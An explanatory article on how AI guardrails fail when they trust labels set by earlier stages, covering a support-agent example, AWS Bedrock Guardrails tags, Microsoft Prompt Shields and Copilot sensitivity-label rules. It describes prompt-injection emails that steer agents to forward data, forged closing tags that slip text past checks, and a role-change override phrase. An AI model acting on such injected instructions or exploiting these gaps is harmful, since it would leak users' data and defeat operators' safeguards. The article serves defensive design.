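# Guardrails That Trust Upstream Labels in Multistage AI Systems

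## What labels are and why guardrails depend on them

Many AI systems are chains of smaller programs. One program receives a message, another sorts it, a language model drafts an answer, and a tool makes a payment or sends an email. The earlier stages attach labels to the data. A label is a field that describes the data, such as its source, its file type, how sensitive it is, or how far to trust it. Guardrails later in the chain are checks outside or around a model that block, filter or reroute data, or ask a person for approval. A guardrail often decides by reading a label from an upstream (earlier) stage, without examining the data again.

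A system has a single-field dependency when a safety decision depends on one label and nothing else would catch an error in that label. This design can be sensible, but if the label is wrong, the guardrail can work as designed and still let through what it is meant to stop.

Labels are older than language models. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *label* in a general sense (an identifier attached to a set of data elements) and a security sense (information that represents the security level of an object). A separate NIST standard specifies how networked computers should write security labels so that the receiving machine can control access to the data and handle it properly. The newer difficulty is that one stage is now a language model, which takes in labels, instructions and data as a single run of text.

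### A support agent, stage by stage

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent, a language model that can call tools, to answer its support email. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and she wants a refund.

The mail gateway receives the message, compares the sender with the customer database and attaches a sender label, either "verified customer" with an account number or "unknown sender". It also marks the message as text from outside the shop. A small classifier then reads the message and adds a topic label. Next, a search program fetches documents that might help: the returns policy, the order record, and an internal sheet listing how much staff may refund without asking a manager. Each document carries the sensitivity label that an employee chose when filing it. The agent calls the courier's tracking tool, whose result has the source label "courier", then calls the refund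 tool and writes the reply.

| Stage | Label it sets | Guardrail that reads the label |
|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | Sender: verified customer or unknown | Refund gate: pays small refunds to verified customers, sends all others to staff |
| Mail gateway | Source: outside the shop | Injection scanner: scans outside text, skips the shop's own |
| Topic classifier | Topic: refund, delivery, legal complaint | Router: hands legal complaints to a person |
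| Document search | Sensitivity: public or internal, copied from the filing system | Outgoing filter: blocks replies that draw on internal documents |
| Courier's tracking tool | Source: courier | Injection scanner |

None of these guardrails verifies the fact it relies on. The refund gate reads a field that the gateway filled in and does not check who sent the email.

The scanner looks for prompt injection, which is text in material a model reads that causes the model to act against its user's or developer's intent. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an email from an unknown sender whose hidden instructions direct an email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre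 in December 2025, David C explains that this works because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. If the shop wants to separate its own rules from a stranger's email, it has to do so largely outside the model, and labels are one way to do that.

### Why designers use them

The most obvious reason guardrails depend on labels is that labels let them avoid repeated scanning. Without a source label, the scanner would have to process the returns policy every time a customer asked about a return, even though the text had not changed over the last thousand requests.

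The label also prevents false alarms. A returns policy is full of commands ("refund the customer within fourteen days"), and a detector that looks for commands may well flag it. It is easier to label the text as written by the shop than to build a detector that can infer this from the wording.

Human attention is even scarcer than computing time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems and found that 15 asked users to approve individual actions as the agent worked. A single coding task can trigger dozens of these requests, and users who get that many start clicking "OK" without reading. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a 2026 account of label-based security for agents, proposes using labels to reduce the interruptions. Software decides the clear cases from the labels and asks the user only when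 an action would, for example, show information to someone who did not already have access to it.

Some facts are not in the content at all. Han (2026) observes in *The Envelope Layer* that when one agent sends a task to another, the claims about who is asking and with what authority sit on the message's "envelope", outside its content. Information about who may read something is also separate from the content. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about sales but has no right to see the figures yet. A classifier cannot tell from the figures that Marco may not see them, but a label listing the readers of Priya's email shows that he is not among them. If Priya had copied Marco in, the agent could answer him without asking Alex.

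Adoption of trust labels is uneven. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 21 systems offered users trust labelling, which they attribute to a mismatch between such labels and how people think about data. Their survey ran to April 2026 and relied on public documentation, so it could have missed labels that users don't see. In May 2026, Microsoft announced label-based controls for developers in its Agent Framework (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026).

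### Integrity, confidentiality and the missing label

An integrity label indicates how far data may be trusted to influence actions, and usually takes values such as "trusted" and "untrusted". A confidentiality label specifies who or what may see the data, such as everyone, staff only, or a list of names. The two are independent. For example, a shop's sheet of refund limits is trusted but secret, while a stranger's email is untrusted but can be shown to the stranger who sent it.

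Integrity labels usually rest on provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and what it passed through. Provenance is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, attaches a source label to every value and states that the label records where the value entered the system, not whether it is correct. A destination that the robot reads off a sign keeps the label "camera" even if the sign is clear and reasonable. Conversely, the shop's gateway can prove that an email came from a customer's account even if the email's complaint about a faulty kettle is false.

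When a system processes labeled data, the output needs a label too. Propagation is the rule that determines the output's label from the labels of its inputs, usually by choosing the most cautious one. Under that rule, processing can lower trust but never raise it, so designers sometimes add endorsement, a deliberate, checked step that changes data from untrusted to trusted. (Some papers call this declassification.) In the shop, a short program might confirm that the courier's note contains a valid tracking number and a date, then pass on those two values as trusted. *Causality Laundering* (2026), a study of agents that call tools, treats safe endorsement as an open problem because the checker must be outside the language model's control and resist manipulation.

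When the label it needs is missing or unclear, a guardrail can fail open, which means allowing the action, or fail closed, which means refusing it. MITRE's *CWE-636* is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses. It describes failing open as a design flaw in which a product responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options. According to MITRE, designers usually let this happen because they want to keep the product working and support costs down. Those are real concerns, because if the gateway's database goes offline for an hour, a refund gate that fails closed sends every refund from that hour to staff.

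### Six ways a label can fail

Labels go wrong at different points between the stage that sets them and the guardrail that reads them. In the shop:

1. Missing. The courier's tool returns a note with no source label, and the scanner skips it because nothing marks it as outside text.
2. Wrong at the source. An employee files the sheet of refund limits as "public", and the outgoing filter lets the agent quote it to a customer.
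3. Forged. A stranger sends an email whose text imitates the gateway's "verified customer" mark, and a later stage takes the imitation for the real thing.
4. Changed after it was checked. The refund gate approves a payment to one account number, and a later step overwrites the number before the refund tool runs.
5. Lost on the way. The agent summarises the internal sheet, the summary carries no sensitivity label, and the outgoing filter treats it as ordinary text.
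6. Correct but not enforced. The internal sheet keeps its label all the way to the reply, but the outgoing filter inspects only attachments and the agent has put the figures in the body.

One incident can involve several of these. If the gateway labels every unlabelled message "internal" by default, a missing label becomes a wrong one, and later stages cannot detect that the label was missing.

A guardrail can detect a missing label, but it cannot detect a false one from the label alone. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) tested both cases on a defence for agents with long-term memory. The defence reads labels that record where each memory came from and whether anyone confirmed it. With provenance missing from 10% of records, it still stopped every unauthorized action, but it also blocked about 11% of legitimate ones. With 20% missing, it blocked about 19%. The defence therefore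 still failed closed, refusing roughly one legitimate action for each missing label. When 10% of the confirmation labels were falsified instead, every legitimate action went through, and the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve their goal, rose from zero to 8.8%. If the falsified labels were spread evenly over the test cases, a forged confirmation worked nearly every time. The paper reasonably excludes such forgery from the threats its defence is meant to handle, but someone running the system would see no rise in refusals to warn them of it.

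Mislabelling means setting a wrong label in good faith, while forgery means setting a label without the right to do so. A guardrail that trusts its labels is exposed to both. *Causality Laundering* acknowledges that its mechanism is "only as good as the trust labels attached to tool outputs". Propagation makes this worse in one respect, because it copies an early mistake onto everything that follows. The general remedy is to cross-check the label against the content or an independent source before acting on it, so that an error gets through only if both the label and the check are wrong.

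Labels can be lost without anyone doing anything wrong, which makes the loss easy to overlook. Microsoft's guidance page *Manage Sensitivity Labels for Agent Embedded File Content* warns that agents become "a label-stripping mechanism" unless administrators configure them to pass on the labels of the files they use. A document that was properly protected in its original location loses that protection once an agent has processed its content.

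Enforcement gaps tend to appear while a system is still growing. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has an experimental mode that keeps a running label on everything the agent has read. Microsoft reports that the mode so far applies its policies to only some GitHub tools, so even an accurate label has no effect on the others.

### Confused deputies and forged cookies

Security engineers encountered this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the computer time-sharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system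 confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing file.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could not refuse to write outside the user's own directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse to write to its own directory either, since someone with proper access might want output there. A list of sensitive files would need an update whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler extra permission. Hardy concluded that the compiler acted on both its own permission and the user's, and had no way to specify which one a request relied on. His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the output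 file instead of a name, and could give only capabilities they held.

The compiler's permission was an accurate label, and the operating system enforced it, but the system had no label recording who chose the file name.

David C applies the idea to language models and calls them "inherently confusable" deputies. David C argues that the classic flaw can be fixed, but a model that cannot separate instructions from data will always carry some of the risk, so designers should limit the damage a confused model can do. One suggested rule is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the material it is processing. Under this rule, the shop's agent would lose its refund tool while it handled an unknown sender's email. I think this is good advice, but it also depends on the sender label, because the program that removes the tool uses that label to identify the sender.

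Three further CWE entries from MITRE cover most of what can go wrong when an attacker is involved. *CWE-807* covers protection mechanisms that rely on an input an untrusted person can modify. A standard example is a website that reads a visitor's role, such as administrator, from a cookie in the visitor's own browser. The entry also covers values altered after a check has run, which is the fourth failure in the shop. *CWE-345*, insufficient verification of data authenticity, is a broader class for products that accept invalid data because they do too little to verify its origin. *CWE-290* covers spoofed identity, and its examples include servers that trust a request because of the network address it carries. MITRE notes that an address can be useful evidence, but "it should not be the single factor required for authentication". This is a warning against single-field dependency, although MITRE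 doesn't use that term.

MITRE's *CWE-441*, the catalogue entry for the confused deputy, describes an intermediary that forwards a request without preserving its original source, so the request appears to come from the intermediary. The label identifying the source is lost when the request is forwarded, and the entry recommends carrying the initiator's identity unaltered to the final target.

For labels that outsiders could tamper with, MITRE recommends keeping the data on the server or attaching a message authentication code, a cryptographic value that reveals any later change. Such a code would protect the shop's account numbers between the refund gate and the refund tool. It would not catch the wrong label on the refund limits, which an employee filed as "public", because the code detects only changes made after it is attached.

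## Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and the tag that marks user input

Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that lets developers run language models from several companies. Its filtering layer, Bedrock Guardrails, checks the prompts sent to those models and the answers they return. An application can put tags around the part of a prompt that Guardrails should check. In effect, the tags are a two-valued integrity label that marks the text inside them as suspect and everything else as safe.

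AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists the filters that a developer can combine into a guardrail. Content filters detect hate, insults, sexual material, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. AWS uses "prompt attack" to mean any attempt to bypass a model's safety training or to override or extract the developer's instructions. Other filters block chosen topics or words, block or mask personal data, and check an answer against its source documents or a set of logical rules. The developer also writes the message that users see in place of blocked text.

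### What the tags are for

A prompt usually combines text from several authors. A single request from the shop's agent might contain the developer's instructions, the returns policy, ten earlier emails and a customer's two-line question. The application assembles the prompt, so it can identify each part.

AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains how an application can mark the passages that need checking by enclosing each one in XML-style opening and closing tags. The tag's name starts with a prefix that AWS reserves and ends with a suffix of up to 20 letters and digits. The application chooses the suffix and declares it in a separate field of the request. It can tag several passages but can't nest the tags.

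One reason to tag only the customer's question is to save money. Guardrail charges depend on the amount of text and the number of safeguards that process it, according to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), so the shop pays for only two lines. The check also takes less time.

The other reason to tag user input is that developers' instructions look like attacks. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives an example in which a bank's developer tells the model that it is a polite banking assistant, and a user then tells it that it is a chemistry expert. The two instructions have the same form, and the second is an attack only because a user wrote it. AWS therefore tells developers to tag the user's part of the prompt so that the filter checks only that part.

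### Tagged text, untagged text and no tags at all

How an application marks text for the guardrail depends on which programming interface it uses. InvokeModel, the lower-level interface, takes tags written into the text, and its streaming version follows the same rules. Converse, which is built for chat, takes a list of separate messages, and the application can wrap passages of those messages in a structured "guard content" block.

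| What the application sends | Most filters | Prompt-attack filter |
|---|---|---|
| InvokeModel: text inside tags | Check it | Checks it |
| InvokeModel: text outside tags | Skip it | Skips it |
| InvokeModel: no tags anywhere | Check the whole prompt | Checks nothing |
| Converse: some messages contain guard blocks | Check the blocks | Checks the blocks |
| Converse: no guard blocks | Check all message text, but not the system prompt | Same |

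If a developer using InvokeModel forgets the tags, most filters fall back to checking everything, which costs more but is safe. The prompt-attack filter instead fails open, and AWS states in a note that the service does not filter prompt attacks when there are no tags. A developer who switched this filter on and saw the others working could easily assume that it was working too.

AWS has a fair reason for the exception, because without tags the filter would have to treat the developer's instructions as user input and would block many harmless applications. But AWS could also have rejected untagged requests with an error, which would have made the mistake obvious. It is stricter about another field. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that an incorrect guardrail identifier in an organisation-wide policy causes every Bedrock call in the affected accounts to fail. This failure is disruptive,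 but somebody will notice it within minutes.

Testing may not reveal a missing tag either. Tags work only through AWS's software development kit, so a developer who tries a guardrail in the web console tests the filters without the tagging code.

The Converse API removes the worst of this problem. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* lists prompt-attack detection among the filters that evaluate message text. If there are no guard blocks, the guardrail evaluates all of that text. It doesn't check the system prompt, where developers put their instructions, unless the developer wraps it in its own guard block.

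AWS is inconsistent about whether guardrails check unwrapped text. It first warns that once any message contains a guard block, the guardrail skips everything outside the blocks. Later, it gives an example in which a word filter still catches a banned word outside them, and explains that the outcome depends on the filters in use. The difference may arise because the blocks in the example are marked for a check on source documents. Developers should test their own configuration before relying on either statement.

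The trace, an optional report on what the guardrail did, can help catch some tagging errors. In one of AWS's examples, the trace records 39 guarded characters out of 72, which matches the 39-character wrapped request for heavy metal songs and the 33-character unwrapped instruction before it. An application could raise an alarm when these counts differ from the ones it expects, but this check would miss a case where it wrapped the wrong 39 characters.

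Converse has a larger gap that tags do not control. A guardrail named in a Converse request does not evaluate tool results, tool descriptions, or the arguments the model writes when it calls a tool. In the shop, the courier's note would reach the model unchecked if the application passed it as a tool result. The field that holds the text acts as the label here, though the developer may never have thought of it as a safety setting.

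In June 2026, AWS added two ways to check tool results. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes an API that lets an application run chosen checks at any step of an agent's work. The API returns scores, and the application decides whether to block. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), published a day later, describes guardrails on the output of every authorised agent action and on the input of every call through a gateway. The gateway design depends less on the caller because the check sits on the route the data takes, whereas a developer using the API can still forget to check a step.

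### Why the suffix should be random

AWS warns against using the same tag in every request and recommends adding a new random suffix each time. A user who knew the tag could write the closing tag into a message, and the guardrail would treat the checked passage as ending there and skip whatever the user wrote next. That closing tag would be a forged label, because only the application should decide where the checked text ends.

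The remedy depends on the order of events. The user finishes the message first and the application picks the suffix afterwards, so the message can contain the correct closing tag only by luck. Length matters as well. AWS accepts any suffix from one character to 20. If capital and small letters count separately, 20 random characters allow about 7 × 10^35 suffixes, while a single character allows 62. The sample code uses a fixed three-letter suffix as an illustration, and a developer who copies it unchanged has the static tag that AWS warns about. (Random field names for tool results, a tested defence covered later, rest on the same idea.)

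A random suffix keeps outsiders from forging the tag, so it is evidence that the application placed the tag. It can't correct an application that puts the tag in the wrong place. Suppose the shop adds a "note for the courier" box to its order form, and a developer inserts the customer's note into the prompt above the tagged question. The guardrail skips the note because it is outside the tag, even though a stranger wrote it and nobody could have guessed the suffix.

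### Search results from "trusted" sources

AWS's example of text to leave untagged comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The example prompt contains the developer's instructions, search results from trusted documentation, and a user's question. AWS suggests that because the instructions and search results are trusted, the developer "may just need" to check the question.

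Leaving documents unscanned is reasonable for some collections. If five employees can edit the returns policy and a manager approves each change, scanning it for attacks on every request would achieve little. Microsoft similarly suggests that developers troubled by false alarms from its document scanner consider exempting trusted sources.

A website or database may be called "trusted" as a whole even though strangers write parts of it. The shop's product pages may include customer reviews, and a support team's archive consists largely of customers' emails. An application that decides whether to tag text based on which collection it came from would leave these reviews and emails unchecked, and the guardrail cannot distinguish a review from a page that the shop's staff wrote.

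This matters because documents can carry prompt injections, which Microsoft calls indirect attacks. In a direct attack, the user is the attacker. AWS's definitions of prompt attacks describe only prompts from users. Tagging the user's question works well for direct attacks, but protection against indirect ones then depends on whoever decided that the search results were safe.

The guardrail also checks the model's answer, so if the model repeats personal data from a search result, the guardrail can still mask it. This check is less effective for an agent that takes actions, because on Converse the guardrail does not evaluate the arguments of a tool call. An instruction hidden in a review could influence a refund without leaving anything suspicious in the reply. The simplest precaution is to tag the search results too, since AWS allows several tagged passages, and to accept the extra cost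 and false alarms. Leaving them untagged is easier to justify when someone has checked who can write to the collection.

AWS's other example is conversation history, which a developer might leave untagged because the guardrail has already checked it. The missing tag then means "checked earlier", which is true only if every message passed through the guardrail when it arrived. Checking each message separately also has limits, because an earlier turn can change what a later one means. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026) reports that AWS announced a restricted preview of session-aware checks on 29 November 2026. These checks also depend on what the caller provides, because the application supplies the system prompt and the earlier turns.

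### Comprehensive and Selective

In a large organisation, a central security team often sets the guardrail, while product teams, each with its own AWS account, write the applications and choose the tags. A product team could then weaken the central guardrail by tagging very little, whether to save money or by mistake.

AWS addressed this with cross-account safeguards, which became generally available on 3 April 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). An administrator can apply one guardrail to every model call across the organisation and choose how far to respect callers' tags. The Comprehensive setting checks all content regardless of tags, while Selective follows them. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* calls Comprehensive the "safer default" for administrators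 who don't want to rely on callers, and recommends Selective for those who trust callers "to tag the right content".

An earlier preview had a single switch that made the guardrail honour or ignore tags. AWS advised setting it to "ignore" to stop member accounts from bypassing the guardrail, but the sample policy below that advice set it to "honor". AWS now lists the switch as deprecated in *AccountEnforcedGuardrailOutputConfiguration*. Its replacement has separate settings for system prompts and messages, and both default to Comprehensive.

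The separation matters when a caller sends no tags, because under Selective the guardrail then checks every message but none of the system prompt. The sample policy in AWS's documentation uses Selective for system prompts and Comprehensive for messages. This is a sensible compromise, since it skips the developer's instructions and stops callers from exempting any part of the conversation from checks. It would still miss search results that a team pasted into the system prompt.

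The Comprehensive setting costs more because the service processes all the text, and checking system prompts may bring back the false alarms that tags were meant to prevent. If the organisation, the account and the request each specify a guardrail, all three run and the strictest result applies, but AWS charges for each enforced guardrail. The Selective setting is cheaper, but it makes the whole organisation depend on a single field, the caller's tag, at least for input checks.

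The "Comprehensive" setting may not cover everything its name suggests. It overrides tags, but AWS says the prompt-attack filter needs tags on InvokeModel and mentions no exception for this setting. Administrators may also want to test whether an enforced guardrail checks tool results. Any filter will also miss some of the harmful content it checks, and AWS itself advertises that Guardrails can block "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content.

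### Separate fields in Microsoft's Prompt Shields

Prompt Shields, Microsoft's equivalent of the prompt-attack filter, has the caller label text slightly differently. According to Microsoft, a request has one field for the user's prompt and another for a list of documents, and the reply gives a separate verdict on the prompt and on each document. The field in which the caller puts the text therefore determines which kind of attack Prompt Shields looks for. For user prompts, this includes attempts to change the system's rules, and for documents it also includes commands to steal data, commit fraud or spread malware.

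This arrangement makes developers less likely to forget indirect attacks, because documents have their own place in the request. Developers who use Prompt Shields through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, can also have it scan tool responses for document attacks. An older Foundry filter works more like Amazon's tags. It checks the latest user message, and the application must mark any documents inside the prompt with a fixed delimiter that Microsoft specifies. Microsoft also asks developers to convert special characters in the documents into escape codes so that the filter can parse the text.

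The caller still has to sort the text into the separate fields. If the shop's application puts a forwarded email in the user field, Prompt Shields checks it for the wrong kind of attack, though it may still catch the problem because the two kinds overlap. Microsoft acknowledges in *Prompt Shields* that the detector can miss attacks even in correctly sorted text, and tells developers to add other layers of validation. If the application leaves a document out of the request, Prompt Shields doesn't check it, and the reply doesn't show that it is missing.

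## Sensitivity labels in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A sensitivity label in Microsoft 365 can stay on a document for years, whereas Bedrock's tags last for a single request. The person who chose the label may have left the company by the time an AI system reads the file. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's documents, email and chats. Many organisations want it not to use some of that material, and they usually enforce this with a rule based on the sensitivity label.

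### How a label keeps a file out of an answer

Microsoft compares a sensitivity label to a stamp on the content. Each organisation defines its own labels, and Microsoft's example company, Contoso, uses Highly Confidential, Confidential, Internal, Public and Personal. An employee can choose a label by hand, a document library can give new and modified files a default label, and an auto-labelling policy can label files whose content matches a description of sensitive data.

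Microsoft Purview, a collection of data security and compliance tools, includes data loss prevention (DLP), which lets administrators write rules to keep sensitive data from going where it shouldn't. A DLP rule for Copilot lists one or more sensitivity labels. When Copilot looks for material to answer a question and finds an item with one of those labels, it doesn't use the item's content. The item can still appear in the answer's citations, so the user may learn that it exists.

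Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of such a rule. The blogger sent an email labelled Confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

Without a rule like this, a label does not necessarily keep Copilot out of a file. A label that only prints "Confidential" at the foot of each page has no effect on what Copilot reads. If a label encrypts the file, Microsoft requires the user to hold two usage rights, VIEW and EXTRACT, before an AI app can return the data, so an administrator can exclude Copilot by withholding EXTRACT. Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026) describes another label setting, which blocks content analysis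 inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The label's name does not show which of these protections apply. In *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, Bertram (2026) therefore advises administrators to open a labelled file and check both its usage rights and whether a DLP rule for Copilot covers it before making any promises to the legal department.

Copilot runs with the permissions of the person asking, so it can't show employees a file that they couldn't open themselves. The DLP rule is for material that employees are allowed to read but the organisation wants to keep out of generated answers.

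### Correct labels, failed enforcement: CW1226324

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders even though the emails carried confidential labels and a DLP rule barred Copilot from processing them. Other folders appeared to be unaffected. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft tracked it as CW1226324.

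Microsoft issued a service advisory on 3 February and attributed the failure to a "code issue". The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, which draws on a log of Microsoft's alerts, reports that the company found the fault and began to deploy a patch within three hours of logging it. The patch was still rolling out on 10 February, and on 19 February Microsoft was still monitoring its progress through the remaining systems. The advisory attracted little attention until the news site BleepingComputer reported on it about two weeks after it appeared. The Stack suggests that this was because Microsoft had worded it mildly, saying only that Copilot Chat was "improperly summarizing email messages".

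Microsoft later told The Stack that Copilot Chat could return content from confidential emails that users had written and that were stored in their own Drafts and Sent Items. It said this "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" and that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but acknowledged that Copilot was supposed to exclude protected content. By then, Microsoft had deployed a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide.

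TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that these folders presumably hold whole threads, including messages that other people wrote. This is compatible with Microsoft's position, because users can already read the threads in their own mailboxes. But the DLP rule was there to restrict what Copilot does with labelled emails, which permissions can't do when the user is allowed to read them. Suppose a manager has sent a labelled email about planned redundancies and then asks Copilot to draft a staff newsletter on the company's plans for the year. The manager is entitled to read the email, but the rule exists to keep its contents out of the newsletter.

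Microsoft did not explain what the code error was or when it entered the product. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros called for a post-incident report on whether the fault had always been there or came with a later change. The Stack could not establish whether a faulty update was released on 21 January or whether that was only when the first complaints came in, so the rule may have been failing for longer than the published dates suggest. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether Copilot had taken data out of any organisation or leaked sensitive information across boundaries inside one.

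The labels and the administrators' rules were correct in this incident, so auditing them would not have revealed the fault. Regularly testing Copilot by placing a labelled message about an invented project in each mail folder and asking about it would have revealed the fault quickly. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros makes a similar point about Microsoft's own testing, since labelled messages obviously end up in Sent Items and the folder is easy to check.

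### Where the rule gets the label

Another enforcement gap came from the design. Until 2026, the label rule covered Office files only if they were in SharePoint or OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage services. A copy on a laptop kept its label, but Copilot in Word could still process it.

Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) explains the cause: AugLoop, a service behind the Office apps, used a file's cloud address to request its label. A file on a laptop has no such address, so AugLoop had no label to check against the rule. Microsoft changed this by having the user's Office application read the label and pass it to AugLoop. Existing rules then applied to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they were stored, without administrators having to reconfigure them. The rollout began in mid-April 2026, and Microsoft's product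 roadmap entry, *RM557255* (2026), listed the change as launched on 17 July.

The new arrangement closes a large gap, but the guardrail now relies on software on the user's machine to report the label accurately. MITRE warns about protection that depends on inputs an untrusted person can modify, and that warning applies here in a mild form. The added risk seems small, because the user can already read the file and, in many organisations, remove its label. The rule mainly protects against carelessness, and it does that better when it covers files on laptops.

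Microsoft excludes calendar invitations and emails sent before 1 January 2025 from the label rule. A company with fifteen years of correctly labelled mail would have protection only for emails sent since that date.

### Sensitive files that nobody labelled

A label rule cannot match a file without a label, so it fails open. Unlabelled files are common, especially old ones. If a library got its default label in 2024, a contract saved there in 2019 and not edited since has no label, but Copilot can still find it. Microsoft acknowledged the problem in November 2026, in a post for its Ignite conference on its *information protection and governance* blog. The post said that AI tools can process files that no one has opened in years, and that protection policies "have nothing to act on" if Purview never classified those files.

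One response is to label the backlog. Microsoft has raised the limit on auto-labelling from 100,000 to 500,000 files a day for each organisation, so a company with ten million matching files would need at least 20 days instead of 100. A newer type of policy, in preview, applies a library's default label to the files already in it without anyone opening them. Redmond (2026), in *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest*, likes the idea but points out that each organisation can have only one such policy, covering at most ten sites. A default label is also a guess based on what files in that library are usually like, so it may be wrong for any particular file.

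The other response is to examine the content. Purview's sensitive information types are definitions that recognise data such as credit card and passport numbers, and organisations can add their own. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Purview Launches New DLP Policy to Control Copilot Prompts* (2025) describes a DLP rule that uses these types to check what people type into Copilot. In Microsoft's example, Copilot refuses to answer prompts that contain EU debit card numbers. A milder version of the rule lets Copilot answer from internal sources but stops it from using the prompt in a web search.

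This rule checks only typed text. If an employee uploads an unlabelled spreadsheet of debit card numbers and asks for a summary, DLP doesn't scan the spreadsheet, although Copilot would refuse the same numbers if they were typed into the prompt. Because the label rule checks a file's label and the content rule checks the typed prompt, neither currently catches what the other misses.

Administrators can't put both conditions in one rule, but they can put a rule for each in the same policy. Microsoft gives no reason, but the supported actions suggest it is because the conditions check different things. The label condition applies to a stored file or email and keeps that item out of the answer, while the content condition applies to the user's prompt and stops the answer or the web search. The restriction matters little in any case, because a rule that required a file to have both a sensitive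 label and sensitive content would block fewer files than the label rule does now and would still miss every unlabelled file. To catch sensitive files that lack labels, an organisation needs to block files when either condition matches, and separate rules can do that once both conditions apply to files.

Microsoft's Ignite post announces a January 2027 public preview of DLP policies that stop Copilot from using files with sensitive data "even when those files aren't labeled". The policies will also cover files that users attach or link to in a prompt. Until then, those files remain unscanned, according to *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026) on the blog Information security and compliance.

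A related control is due for Copilot Cowork, the version of Copilot that carries out long, multistep tasks across several apps. According to Microsoft's *RM570845* (2026), the existing rules for labels and prompts were to reach Cowork in preview in September 2026 and become generally available in October. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft next plans to keep unlabelled sensitive files and emails out of Cowork's answers, with preview and general availability both estimated for January 2027.

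The Cowork control applies to "pre-classified" items, which suggests that it will use the result of an earlier scan. If so, it too depends on an upstream label, though a machine attached this one. A file that Purview has never scanned would have no result, and one scanned three years ago would have a result based on the definitions in use then. Microsoft is addressing this with a recurring refresh, also due in preview in January, which will reclassify old files when a definition changes. In Microsoft's example, the refresh uses a better definition of credit card numbers to detect some in a years-old customer contract that nobody has touched. Better definitions can also change what existing rules block, so Information security and compliance recommends testing new definitions for unexpected blocks and gaps.

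### What a second check is worth

A made-up example shows how much a content check could add to labels. An organisation has 100,000 files, of which 1,000 are sensitive. Its labels miss 10% of the sensitive files, so 100 of them have no label. For simplicity, no harmless file has a sensitive label. A content classifier misses 20% of the sensitive files, or 200, and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,000 harmless files, or 990. Copilot may use a file only if neither the labels nor the classifier mark it as sensitive.

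If the two kinds of error are independent, the classifier misses 20% of the 100 unlabelled files just as it misses 20% of the rest:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 20 files.

A fairly poor classifier has thus removed four fifths of the leaks. But if the errors are not independent, and the classifier's 200 misses include all 100 unlabelled files, the same 100 files get through as before.

| Checks in use | Sensitive files that get through | Harmless files blocked |
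|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 100 | 0 |
| Classifier only | 200 | 990 |
| Both, independent errors | 20 | 990 |
| Both, classifier misses the same files | 100 | 990 |

The number of sensitive files that get through depends on how often the classifier fails on the files that the labels missed, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to that rate. If the labels missed 100 files and the classifier missed 60% of those, 60 would get through. An organisation can estimate the rate by having people search a sample of unlabelled files for sensitive ones and then running the classifier on what they find.

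Sensitivity labels and content rules are likely to miss some of the same files. The shop's sheet of refund limits lists only a few ordinary sums of money, so an employee could easily fail to see it as sensitive, and a pattern for card or passport numbers would find no match. The overlap is worse when an organisation relies on auto-labelling. If the auto-labelling policy and the content rule use the same sensitive information types, the rule will usually miss the same files as the policy, for the same reason. People who label files by hand are less consistent, but their mistakes are more likely to differ from a pattern matcher's.

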